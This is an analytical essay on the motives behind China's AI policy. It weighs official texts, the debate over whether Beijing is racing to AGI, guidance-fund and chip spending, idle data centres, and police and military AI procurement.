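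China also has to find work for its own graduates, more than 12 million of whom left university in 2025. That August, the State Council's "AI Plus" instruction directed officials to assess the employment risks of AI applications and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs, which is consistent with a government worried about automation at home. Beijing could try to protect its own office workers while the technology spread abroad, but open weights would make that harder, because Chinese companies can download them as easily as American ones. Chinese employers also benefit from the domestic price war.

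If version B made the American middle class much poorer, it would also hurt China's exporters by shrinking a market for their goods, including the hardware that free models are supposed to help sell. Total demand might hold up, because automation would shift income from workers to employers and shareholders, who also buy things, but then the American economy would suffer much less damage than planned.

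A defender of the damage explanation can grant all of this and still argue that China would accept losses as long as the United States lost more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. States that fear each other may care less about how rich they are than about whether they are richer than their rivals, since a richer rival can buy more weapons. The attack might also be cheap, since training a leading open model costs a small fraction of the tens of billions in the example above.

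This objection has force, but whether the plan is worthwhile depends on the amounts involved. Suppose that giving models away costs China $10 billion a year, mostly in fees its companies could have charged. If the United States loses $18 billion, the plan is worthwhile for a Chinese government that values each dollar of American loss at more than about 56 cents of its own money. If American research suffers and the loss is $38 billion, the threshold drops to about 26 cents. But if usage doubles and the United States ends up $3 billion better off, concern for relative gains cannot justify the plan, because China has spent $10 billion helping its rival.

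Gains to other countries complicate the calculation further. In the example, foreign buyers save $18 billion, and they include Japan, India and European states as well as China's friends. A government that worries about its relative position has to worry about some of these countries' gains too.

A concern with relative gains better explains a narrower aim. Thompson argues that China does not want the United States to have an advantage in AI that nobody else shares. Open models serve that aim even if American companies save money by using them, because the models give other countries access to something close to the best AI available. A Chinese official with this goal would care far more about how far ahead the American labs were and who else could use comparable models than about white-collar unemployment in the United States.

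## Reading what governments say about their aims

A government has to tell people what it wants them to do, and in China many of these instructions are public. The State Council publishes orders to the provinces, ministries publish plans with targets, and state media carry summaries of Party leaders' private discussions. These texts show what leaders told officials to work towards, though not what anyone secretly wants. They are useful as long as the reader knows who issued each text, whom it was for, and what had already happened by then.

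### Who issued it

The most authoritative Chinese texts are those that bind the whole state. The Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Communist Party, sets the direction. The National People's Congress, the legislature, adopts a Five-Year Plan of national priorities, and the State Council issues orders on particular subjects. In the notice that opens *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), for example, the State Council tells every provincial government and ministry to implement the plan carefully. Ministries then fill in the details. The industry ministry followed the 2017 plan with a three-year programme, mainly about combining AI with manufacturing. DigiChina, a Stanford translation project, published the programme in English as *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*.

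Xi's speeches carry more weight than any ministry's plan, but they are less specific, and often only a summary appears. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS notes that Xi's richest earlier remarks on AI came from Politburo study sessions, half-day seminars that outsiders know only from such summaries. State academies and think tanks carry less weight because they only advise.

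It is harder to judge how much weight state media deserve. After an important meeting, the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, may print an article explaining what a new phrase means, and officials will read it as guidance. A scholar's signed opinion in the same paper deserves less weight, and a scholar's remarks at a conference deserve even less.

Lower-ranking documents also copy language from higher-ranking ones. In April 2025 Xi said that the next Five-Year Plan should give a more prominent place to "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* describes how the language then spread down the hierarchy. If forty provincial documents contain the phrase, together they are one piece of evidence about what Beijing wants, though each may also show what officials in that province think it is wise to repeat.

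### Whom it was for, and when

On 8 July 2026 Xi told a meeting of scientists in Beijing that China must speed up efforts to achieve "high-level self-reliance and strength", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). The next day Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for mobilising resources nationwide to the same end, as Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026) reported. On 17 July Xi spoke in front of foreign guests in Shanghai and did not mention self-reliance. He urged countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

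The Beijing and Shanghai speeches may both reflect real policy, since a country can make its own chips and give away software at the same time. Openness also appears in texts written for domestic use. In its "AI Plus" instruction of August 2025, the State Council (2025) encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes at length from the summary of Xi's April 2025 study session, which already described AI as a potential "international public good" and promised help for poorer countries. Xi therefore didn't invent this generous language for his guests in Shanghai, though what he meant by it remains uncertain.

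A second comparison is between the Chinese and English versions of the same speech. Western reports quoted Xi as saying "we must" encourage open source, while the official English version has "we should". The Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), uses 要, which can mean either, in a sentence with no subject. The grammar therefore doesn't show whether Xi was committing China to something or advising everyone. Otherwise the two versions differ little, and the Chinese contains no tougher message.

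A policy text can only help explain decisions made after it was published. The AI Plus instruction has a section on open source, but it came out seven months after DeepSeek released R1, so it can't have caused that release. It could have influenced the later release of Kimi K3. In its annual work report of March 2026, the government boasted that Chinese models had led the growth of the global open-source ecosystem. The commercial explanation predicts this kind of praise after the fact.

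The language of self-reliance needs the same check. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out that officials drafted the previous plan before the American chip controls of 2022 to 2025, and that the new plan is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks. This suggests that the controls hardened Chinese policy. They didn't create it, though, since China set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030, as the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026. Chan (2026) adds that American restrictions then put the effort "into high gear".

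### What the Chinese texts support

| Text | Main stated aims | Explanations it supports most |
|---|---|---|
| State Council's AI plan, July 2017 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030; build a large AI industry; share research between civilian and military users | Growth, prestige, security |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | Develop "general" AI and an innovation ecosystem around it | Growth, weakly |
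| Xi's Politburo study session, April 2025 | Chinese chips and software; practical applications | Self-reliance, growth |
| State Council's AI Plus instruction, August 2025 | Spread AI through the economy, public services and government | Growth |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | AI in every sector; breakthroughs in chips and basic software; AI-equipped armed forces | Self-reliance, growth, security |
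| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Open source, global rules, help for developing countries | Prestige, growth |

China's 2017 plan set targets for 2030 of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry and 10 trillion yuan for related industries, according to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. Targets like these fit the growth explanation, but even the plan's translators disagreed about what it meant. One of their readings in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* was that the plan belonged to the tradition of central planning and was "not a moonshot". Another was that its drafters were manoeuvring for position within the bureaucracy.

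The AI Plus instruction is more useful because it is detailed. Its goal is for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It also directs officials to promote agents in software, finance, law, business services and trade. According to version B of the damage explanation, China wants to destroy these kinds of knowledge work abroad. A state that believed cheap AI would ruin a country's office economy would be unlikely to promote it in its own law firms and banks as fast as possible. Beijing worries about job losses at home, but it treats the technology as good for the economy that adopts it.

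China's 15th Five-Year Plan is more combative in tone. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and noted military metaphors about storming fortified positions and a call to win the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises the armed forces' shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, which supports the security explanation.

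The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* cites an explanation of the phrase in Study Times, the journal of the Central Party School. The Study Times article compares the measures to the American CHIPS and Science Act and the European Chips Act, and mentions legislation, massive subsidies and requirements to produce locally. This is aggressive industrial policy and may well hurt foreign chip companies, but the article describes building up China's supply, not damaging other countries'.

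None of the six texts states an aim of harming a foreign economy, though they contain a great deal about winning. In 2018 Xi called AI a lever for seizing the initiative in global technological competition, and the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* describes the new Five-Year Plan as a bid for "geopolitical leverage" as well as growth. But wanting to win a technological competition is different from wanting to harm a rival's economy.

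The nearest thing to a hostile economic aim comes from outside the AI texts. In an April 2020 speech, later published in the Party journal Qiushi, Xi said China should make international production chains more dependent on it, so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies and retaliate if they did. This threat is conditional and supports the self-reliance explanation, with dependence abroad as a kind of insurance. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks open models offer a similar opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She infers this from Xi's speech in Shanghai, though he doesn't say so there.

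The Shanghai speech is better evidence for the narrower aim that Ben Thompson attributes to China, which is to deny the United States an exclusive advantage. Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and criticised the overuse of national security as a justification, plainly referring to American chip controls. His words show what Beijing opposes more clearly than why, because a Chinese leader would object to an American monopoly whether he feared for China's safety or its exports.

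### Is Beijing racing to artificial general intelligence?

A separate dispute, over whether Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), depends on many of the same texts. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Many people in American AI companies expect it soon, and some expect that it would then improve itself so quickly that whoever had it first would gain a lasting lead. If Beijing were racing for that lead, the security explanation would be much stronger, and its tolerance of open releases would be harder to understand.

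In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson (2025) argues that the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has begun. Johnson writes that the 2017 plan already set general AI as a research goal, Xi's 2018 study session made it a matter of national power, and local governments then experimented. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, the city published measures on general AI in 2023, and Shanghai followed in 2025. Johnson sees the AI Plus instruction as the point at which AGI entered national planning, and the spread of ordinary applications as part of the same strategy, since it pays for the research and maintains public support.

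Johnson's evidence on local policy is solid, but the article overstates what the national texts say. Johnson writes in one place that the 2017 plan included the Chinese term for general AI and in another that policy in those years did not use it. The AI Plus targets that Johnson calls "AGI-linked" are adoption rates for devices and agents, and Chan notes that the document does not directly mention AGI. Johnson translates a line from the April 2025 session as "seize the decisive opportunity", although the Chinese, 占领先机, has no word for "decisive". Later in the article, Johnson translates it as "gaining the upper hand", which is much closer.

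*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also describes AGI as a goal of the national government. Its evidence comes mainly from Wuhan, where two state-backed groups are putting AI into factories and public services and building a "social simulator", a virtual society with millions of members. The researchers involved believe that AI which learns from a real environment will develop into general intelligence. In January 2025, according to the paper, China's main science funding body included part of this work in its guide to AGI research. This is good evidence that the central state funds research under the AGI label, but it doesn't show how much the state spends or how soon it expects results.

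Those who doubt that China is racing to build AGI point to its priorities. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, contrasts American preoccupation with AGI with the study session's emphasis on applications. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* similarly contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati also sees an emphasis on applications, but says Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

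The newsletter ChinaTalk set out both sides in early 2025 as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer's best evidence was that the Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan of AI finance over five years and that DeepSeek's founder had met Xi within weeks of the company's breakthrough. The Skeptic replied that the finance was spread over robotics, new materials and much else, and that a ministry's call for AGI projects described data centres with just 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

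*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) offers three tests that don't depend on what anyone says. A state sprinting towards AGI would import every advanced chip it could, take over private data centres to pool their computing power, and stop its companies from publishing their best models. In February 2026 Beijing was doing none of these. The tests are better at detecting a sprint than a long race, because a government that expected AGI in fifteen years might sensibly accept fewer foreign chips now to have a domestic chip industry later. The evidence on the third test has also shifted slightly since then, as Beijing proposed controls on exports of some AI technologies in October 2026.

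Much of the disagreement is about what counts as racing. Hannas and colleagues count a state as racing if it has AGI as a goal and funds several routes to it. ChinaTalk requires a belief that AGI will probably arrive within years and justify huge investment. Both sides can therefore accept nearly all of each other's facts. They also look at different actors. The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba openly say they are pursuing AGI, and so do some state institutes, but the State Council has not organised national policy around it.

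The doubters' evidence is also getting old, since most of it dates from before the summer of 2026. In Shanghai, Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", and Arcesati notes that the speech contained his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. Xi may be taking very advanced AI more seriously than he did in early 2025, but that is not the same as racing to build it.

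### The trouble with 通用人工智能

The Chinese term at the centre of this dispute is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, 通用, mean "general" in the sense of "for general use". A translator can write "artificial general intelligence", which an American reader will take to mean a machine as capable as a human, or "general-purpose AI", which the same reader will take to mean something like a chatbot.

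Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang consider this a false problem. In an interview with Mercy Kuo (Kuo, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*), they explain that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea that Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is convincing evidence of what scientists mean by the term, but a politician who picks it up later may mean something looser.

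The Politburo used the term "general AI" in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The People's Daily then ran an article explaining the term, which both Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic cite as proof that the leaders meant general-purpose AI. The article contrasts general AI with specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks. But the passage Chan quotes says that general AI is "also known as strong AI", an older name for something close to AGI, and that it can draw inferences as people do. The article's examples, such as combining text, images and speech and applying past experience to a new task, are things a good language model could soon do. The article seems to describe one broad category that includes both general-purpose AI and AGI.

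The 15th Five-Year Plan shows how much the choice of translation can matter. It promises to "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能, which Trivium China calls the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Yet the same term appears in the 2017 plan, in a passing mention of mathematical models and theory. If the term means AGI, the State Council had already referred to AGI nine years earlier, and if it means general-purpose AI, the new plan doesn't refer to AGI either. A post on the forum LessWrong had the headline *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, and commenters soon disputed the translation.

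Context is a better guide than the dictionary to what a writer means by 通用. If the text contrasts it with 专用, "specialised", the writer probably means general-purpose. An industry ministry statement of June 2025 makes a similar contrast between "general" and "industry-specific" large models, though Johnson treats it as evidence of an AGI strategy. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, clearly means AGI when he describes a system with human-level abilities that will lead to AI capable of improving itself. The surrounding verbs matter too, since officials must make "decisive breakthroughs" in chips but only "explore" general AI. The writer Johanna Costigan observes that the work report for 2026, which covers the year's immediate tasks, leaves general AI out.

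### Counting motives in bulk

Researchers who pick out individual texts can easily find whatever they are looking for. Economists have tried to avoid this by recording the stated aims of thousands of policies across all industries, not just AI.

*The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) introduces the New Industrial Policy Observatory, a database that records the motives officials gave for more than 2,500 government measures from 2023. The most common motive, in over a third of cases, was the competitiveness of strategic industries, followed by climate change. When China, the European Union or the United States subsidised a product, there was roughly a three in four chance that one of the others would subsidise the same product within a year. A policy that officials justify as promoting competitiveness may therefore be partly a response to a rival's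 subsidy, a motive governments seldom announce.

Juhász, Lane and colleagues (2022), in *The Who, What, When, and How of Industrial Policy*, used a language model to classify descriptions of trade-related measures from 2010 onwards. They trained the model on a sample that people had labelled by hand, according to whether the stated goal was to change what a country's economy produces. They found that industrial policy was growing and that rich countries used it most. Their method identifies industrial policy, but it was not designed to distinguish a growth motive from a hostile one.

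The largest of these efforts covers only China. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) uses language models to extract information from about 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. The information includes each policy's objective, target industry and tools, and whether it supported or restrained the industry. Researchers can use this data to trace how goals spread from Beijing to the provinces and how local priorities differ. But the documents end in the year ChatGPT appeared, before nearly all the decisions that people now argue about.

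Measuring stated aims across many policy documents reduces cherry-picking but can't correct for what governments leave out. Even if governments often intended to harm a foreign economy, these databases would rarely show it, because officials would describe the policy as serving competitiveness or security. Simple counts also give a city's notice the same weight as a State Council order, and they count a slogan again each time an official copies it.

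### Why official words are weak evidence

Statements about aims are easy to make, and officials have reasons to use popular terms. In December 2023 the city of Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, hosted a general AI competition that attracted more than 120 companies. Johnson cites it as a sign that AGI is gaining prominence in the Chinese system. But Ulanqab is also one of the places where China concentrates its data centres, so it has computing capacity to sell and good reason to host a competition under any popular name. The industry ministry's 2023 funding call grouped general AI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse, which suggests that the ministry was listing exciting technologies rather than treating general AI as uniquely important.

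Quotations also seem more official as they are repeated. In February 2025 Gao Wen, the head of a state laboratory in Shenzhen, wrote in the People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Gao once briefed Xi on AI, so his view carries more weight than an outsider's, but he is still one scientist, whose field would benefit if the leadership agreed. Once a foreign report attributes the quotation to "Chinese state media", or just "China", readers can no longer tell that it is one scientist's view. A similar problem affects the work of Hannas and colleagues, who rely partly on institutes' websites and announcements. An institute that depends on state money will naturally describe its own project as a national goal.

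Governments may also keep their aims secret. Chan argues that if Beijing were hiding an AGI programme, it would probably stop Chinese executives from talking about AGI so much. This isn't very persuasive, since a secret programme could exist alongside open public debate. A government would be even less likely to publish a plan to damage the American economy, because doing so would invite retaliation and frighten customers.

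The absence of such a plan from the public texts is therefore only weak evidence against the damage explanation. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that Beijing has such a plan at 20 per cent, and thinks a government with one would reveal it in a public document one time in twenty. Finding nothing should lower the estimate only to about 19 per cent. A clear statement in a State Council order would raise it enormously, because a government without the plan would almost never write one.

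The detailed instructions are stronger evidence than the silence, because officials have to act on them. Beijing can praise openness in Shanghai without having to do anything further, but when it tells its own banks and law firms to adopt AI agents, it has to deal with the results. Similar evidence for the damage explanation would be an order telling the officials who would have to cover the losses to keep AI prices low in America, even when Chinese companies wanted to raise them.

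## Following the money: funds, subsidies and government purchases

An order to cover AI companies' losses abroad would cost money, and public spending usually leaves traces, such as a fund's shareholding, a line in a city budget or a notice that a police department has signed a contract. Spending is better evidence than a speech, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. The most useful details are who gets the money, what they have to do for it, and whether a private investor would have paid for the same thing anyway.

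Even the destination of the money can mislead, because money is fungible. Suppose a city gives an AI company 1 billion yuan towards a data centre that the company would have built anyway. This frees 1 billion yuan of the company's own money for research, dividends or a price cut in America, but the city's accounts show only a data centre. The destination is therefore good evidence of what officials thought they were buying, but weaker evidence of the money's actual effect.

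### Who pays whom

| Instrument | Who decides | Who receives | Explanation the pattern favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance-fund equity | Central, provincial and city agencies, and the managers of funds they invest in | Thousands of firms, many in poorer provinces | Growth, often local |
| Chip funds | Central government | Chip makers and their suppliers | Self-reliance |
| Compute vouchers | Provinces and cities | Firms that train models | Growth, weakly |
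| Cheap electricity | Inland provinces | Data-centre operators | Growth; self-reliance where it favours Chinese chips |
| Adoption subsidies | Ministries, cities, the central bank | Factories and other users in China | Growth |
| Research grants | Ministries and science funding bodies | Universities and institutes | Depends on the project |
| Government purchases | The agency that will use the product | AI suppliers | Security for police and army, growth for hospitals and schools |

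Economists have measured guidance funds more thoroughly than any of the other instruments. According to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a typical fund gets its money from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. A government agency makes the investment decisions and keeps a veto, but 73 per cent of the money first goes into other funds, whose managers choose the companies. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* describes how the central government's geopolitical ambitions compete with the interests of private investors and the career interests of local leaders, and why Beijing finds the funds hard to supervise.

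Governments below the national level also created funds partly because the rules on fund spending were looser than those on ordinary budgets. They set up an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links the growth since 2014 to a reform of the national Budget Law. From 2019 the average fell to 115 a year, as the economy slowed and regulators tightened the rules. If rivalry with the United States had been the main reason for creating funds, the number created each year should have risen in that period, as the technology dispute worsened. However, the amount the funds invested in AI kept growing.

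The chip funds have a narrower purpose. The third round of the national chip fund raised $47.5 billion in May 2024, and Kotasthane and colleagues put state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion, about three times what the American CHIPS Act allocated. Chip factories take years to build, so this investment would be slow to help any company undercut OpenAI. It makes more sense if the government expects other countries to keep restricting its chip supply.

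Provinces and cities run the voucher and electricity schemes. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, according to Luong, and the data centres often use Chinese-made chips. In May, Shanghai promised AI companies an extra 1 billion yuan a year for five years, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026). In July, the city announced support of up to 20 million yuan ($2.95 million) for a single project in fields such as industrial software and AI agents for factories, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026).

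Other subsidies go to customers. Luong reports that Beijing subsidises API access and model licences because people in China are less willing to pay for software. Since April 2024, the central bank has also lent cheaply to commercial banks so that they will finance new technology and equipment. The facility started at 500 billion yuan and has since been enlarged. Global Neighbours' *China expands loan support for tech innovations and equipment upgrades* lists AI among the 14 sectors the scheme now covers, alongside shops and modern farming. These measures make AI cheaper for users in China. Under version A of the damage explanation, in which the target is American AI companies, Beijing would be expected to give similar help to users in America.

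Research grants are the hardest to interpret. China's government budgeted 1.24 trillion yuan, about $170 billion, for science and technology in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, but that covers every field from medicine to space. Beraja and colleagues cite an older estimate that public spending on AI research was up to $10 billion in 2018. A grant for machine translation could serve an exporter, a hospital or an intelligence agency, so the purpose of the funding is hard to judge without looking at individual projects.

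### Why the totals disagree

Estimates of what Chinese technology companies spent on AI in 2025 differ by a factor of more than two. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of less than $40 billion for the major cloud providers and a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion. China Banking News cites a Renmin University forecast of 490 billion yuan, about $68 billion. The Renmin figure includes ByteDance, which is missing from Luong's list of cloud providers, and the three big state-controlled telecoms operators, so it does not measure private spending alone. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent at least $350 billion in 2025, roughly four to nine times as much as these estimates.

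The gap in private investment is even wider. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025. That was 23 times as much as in China, which implies a Chinese total of about $12 billion.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | about $12 billion | $286 billion |
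| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2025 | from under $40 billion to $98 billion | at least $350 billion |
| Public money for AI | $184 billion in guidance-fund investment, 2000–2023 | $20 billion in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 |

The last row does not mean that the Chinese state spends nine times as much on AI as the American one. Guidance funds buy shares that they may later sell at a profit, whereas a government does not recover a grant. The American total, which also comes from Stanford HAI, covers fewer years and leaves out public shareholdings. State money still matters a great deal within China. If nearly all of the $184 billion was invested after 2015, the funds invested around $20 billion a year, more than China's private investors put into AI in 2025.

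The $184 billion also depends on a generous definition of AI. Beraja and colleagues counted any company whose registered line of business included a keyword such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation". They found 1.4 million AI companies this way, 9,623 of which had received money from the funds. The data end in 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, so the funds can't have put much of the money into competing with it.

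Adding the $150 billion for semiconductors to the $184 billion would nearly double the total, but many of those chips go into phones and cars, and some of the money may already be in the guidance-fund figures. China Daily (2026) cites an estimate from a research institute under the industry ministry that the AI industry was worth 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, but that figure measures the industry's size, not how much the state has invested in it.

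Announcements tend to exceed spending. In April 2026 Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund, but the city plans to use a "small investment" of its own to attract "large capital" from private investors (Song 2026, *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*). Similarly, the guidance-fund study gives the funds' total capital as $912 billion, but if $184 billion was 23 per cent of what they invested, they had invested only about $800 billion.

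When funds invest in other funds, it is easy to count the same money more than once. Suppose a central fund puts 10 billion yuan into a provincial fund. The provincial fund adds 10 billion and passes all 20 billion to a city fund, which adds another 10 billion and invests all 30 billion in companies. The funds' announced sizes are 10, 20 and 30 billion yuan, which add up to 60 billion, but companies have received only 30 billion. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by following shareholdings through up to four layers of funds, until they could trace more than 90 per cent of the money to businesses that make something.

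Local and national statistics can also measure different things under the same name. AI companies in Beijing raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than 30 per cent of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). This implies a national total of around 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion) in six months, more than three times Stanford HAI's figure for private investment in all of 2025. Financing probably grew quickly, but the city's figure may also include state money and sales of shares to the public.

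### Half-empty data centres

The three provinces that offered cheap power had trouble filling their data centres. Customers were using just 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, according to Luong, who cites a July 2025 article about a planned national cloud service to sell the rest. The figure may well be out of date, since Chinese demand for AI has soared. ByteDance's Doubao alone now processes more than 180 trillion tokens a day.

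The surplus looks more like the work of provincial officials than a national strategy. They had land and cheap power, saw that Beijing favoured AI, and built data centres before they had customers. A state preparing to flood America with cheap AI would have wanted the idle machines running, since the buildings and chips were already there and serving another customer would have cost little beyond electricity, while one rushing to build the most powerful models would have put the chips where developers could use them. The surplus therefore fits the growth explanation, or at least growth policy carried out badly.

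China had spare computing capacity while its leading developers complained of a shortage. Both can be true if the idle chips are old, scattered or far from customers. Training a leading model takes many advanced chips working together, while older ones can handle much of the everyday work of answering questions.

Overbuilding can still hurt foreign competitors. Kotasthane and colleagues compare AI to solar panels and electric cars, where cheap capital and official encouragement led Chinese firms to build far more than they could sell at home, and they became the world's default suppliers at prices others couldn't match. No official has to intend that outcome when the building starts. A later decision to pay companies to sell the surplus abroad at a loss would be a separate act with its own motive, and the payments would appear in somebody's accounts.

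### Where state investors differ from private ones

Private investors are a useful benchmark for state funds. If both invest in the same things, the state's choices are little evidence of any aim beyond finding promising companies. Any special purpose should appear where their investments differ.

Government and private funds put similar shares of their investment into AI as a whole, 23 and 21 per cent respectively, according to Beraja and colleagues, who compared 1,863 government funds with 331,302 investments by private ones. A government that saw AI as a weapon, or as a race it had to win whatever the expense, would presumably have favoured it more heavily than profit-seeking investors did. But the two portfolios may look alike partly because private investors copy the state. In 71 per cent of cases where a company received both kinds of money, the government invested first. Private investors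 were especially likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly and the company had little track record. They seem to treat a state stake as a sign of official favour.

Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread roughly in line with where AI companies are, with some tilt towards poorer provinces. In those provinces, more of the government money comes from the companies' home region, as one would expect if officials were trying to develop their own part of the country.

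Government and private funds also choose different companies. At the time of investment, companies with private backing had produced three times as much software as those with government backing. The government-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their output by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023. But a smaller company can grow by a higher percentage while adding fewer products. A company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500 per cent, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400 per cent but adds more than twice as many products. Companies with private backing still produced more software overall. Beraja and colleagues take the growth as evidence that officials do not simply waste the money or give it to friends, but leave open whether the returns justify the cost.

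Later research has found differences in other industries. Using data on the whole Chinese venture-capital market, Cheng, Xu and Yang found that government funds concentrate more heavily on manufacturing than private funds do. *Industrial policy in a new era* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2026) found that private capital generally pulled back during the trade war of 2018 and 2019, while government funds kept investing in the manufacturing industries that American tariffs had hit. A purely commercial investor would have had little reason to do that. The pattern is consistent with a state that wants its industries to withstand foreign pressure, although local officials trying to save jobs would have done the same.

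These averages can't rule out a small programme with a different aim. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the handful of other companies whose models worry American labs are a tiny fraction of the 9,623 firms, and a few billion dollars in subsidies to them would be a small share of the $184 billion total. State money may also have become more focused since 2023. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes state investors leading some of the industry's largest financing rounds and argues that their terms now strongly influence what companies build. Those terms would be better evidence of the state's aims than any national total, because they would show whether a fund had asked a developer to publish its weights, use Chinese chips or hold down its prices abroad.

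### Police purchases after unrest

The timing of police spending helps to separate the growth explanation from the security explanation. A city that buys facial recognition to support its technology companies has no particular reason to buy more after a protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI-tocracy*, using news data on 9,267 separate protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared these events with a database of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one contract, from August 2018, a city police department in the northeast ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

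Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest, with only a small increase just before the unrest. This could still be a coincidence if, for example, protests were more common in cities that were growing quickly and buying more of everything. The researchers therefore also used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but is outside police control. They found a similar effect on purchases when they looked only at the unrest that local weather predicted. This method works only if the weather does not affect police technology budgets in some other way, such as by damaging the local economy. The main result holds after allowing for local government revenue.

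Other purchases and hiring support the same conclusion. Places with unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras, and police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer people and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. The AI also appears to have reduced unrest, since weather that normally brings unrest brought less of it where the police had already bought a lot of AI. AI purchases by other public bodies had no such effect, so it is less likely that unrest fell simply because the places buying AI were richer or calmer.

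This is some of the best evidence for any of the six explanations because it links particular purchases to the events that prompted them. But it covers only part of Chinese AI policy, since the buyers were local, the technology was facial recognition, and the data end before the boom in language models. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they can only infer the political motive from the timing, and they don't claim that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation.

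### What the army buys

Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University centre, have used procurement notices to study military purchasing. Their first large collection, available as CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, contained 343 contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. CSET judged from these in 2021 that the PLA was investing roughly as much in AI as the American military, though eight months of public notices are limited evidence for that conclusion.

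McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. That is about eight times as many as in the earlier collection, but the period is three times as long and the search method was different, so the difference doesn't measure growth in the army's purchases. A fairer comparison is within the new data, between May to December of 2023 and the same months of 2024. The number of contracts rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 per cent (the report mistakenly gives 16 per cent), and their total value rose by 12.5 per cent.

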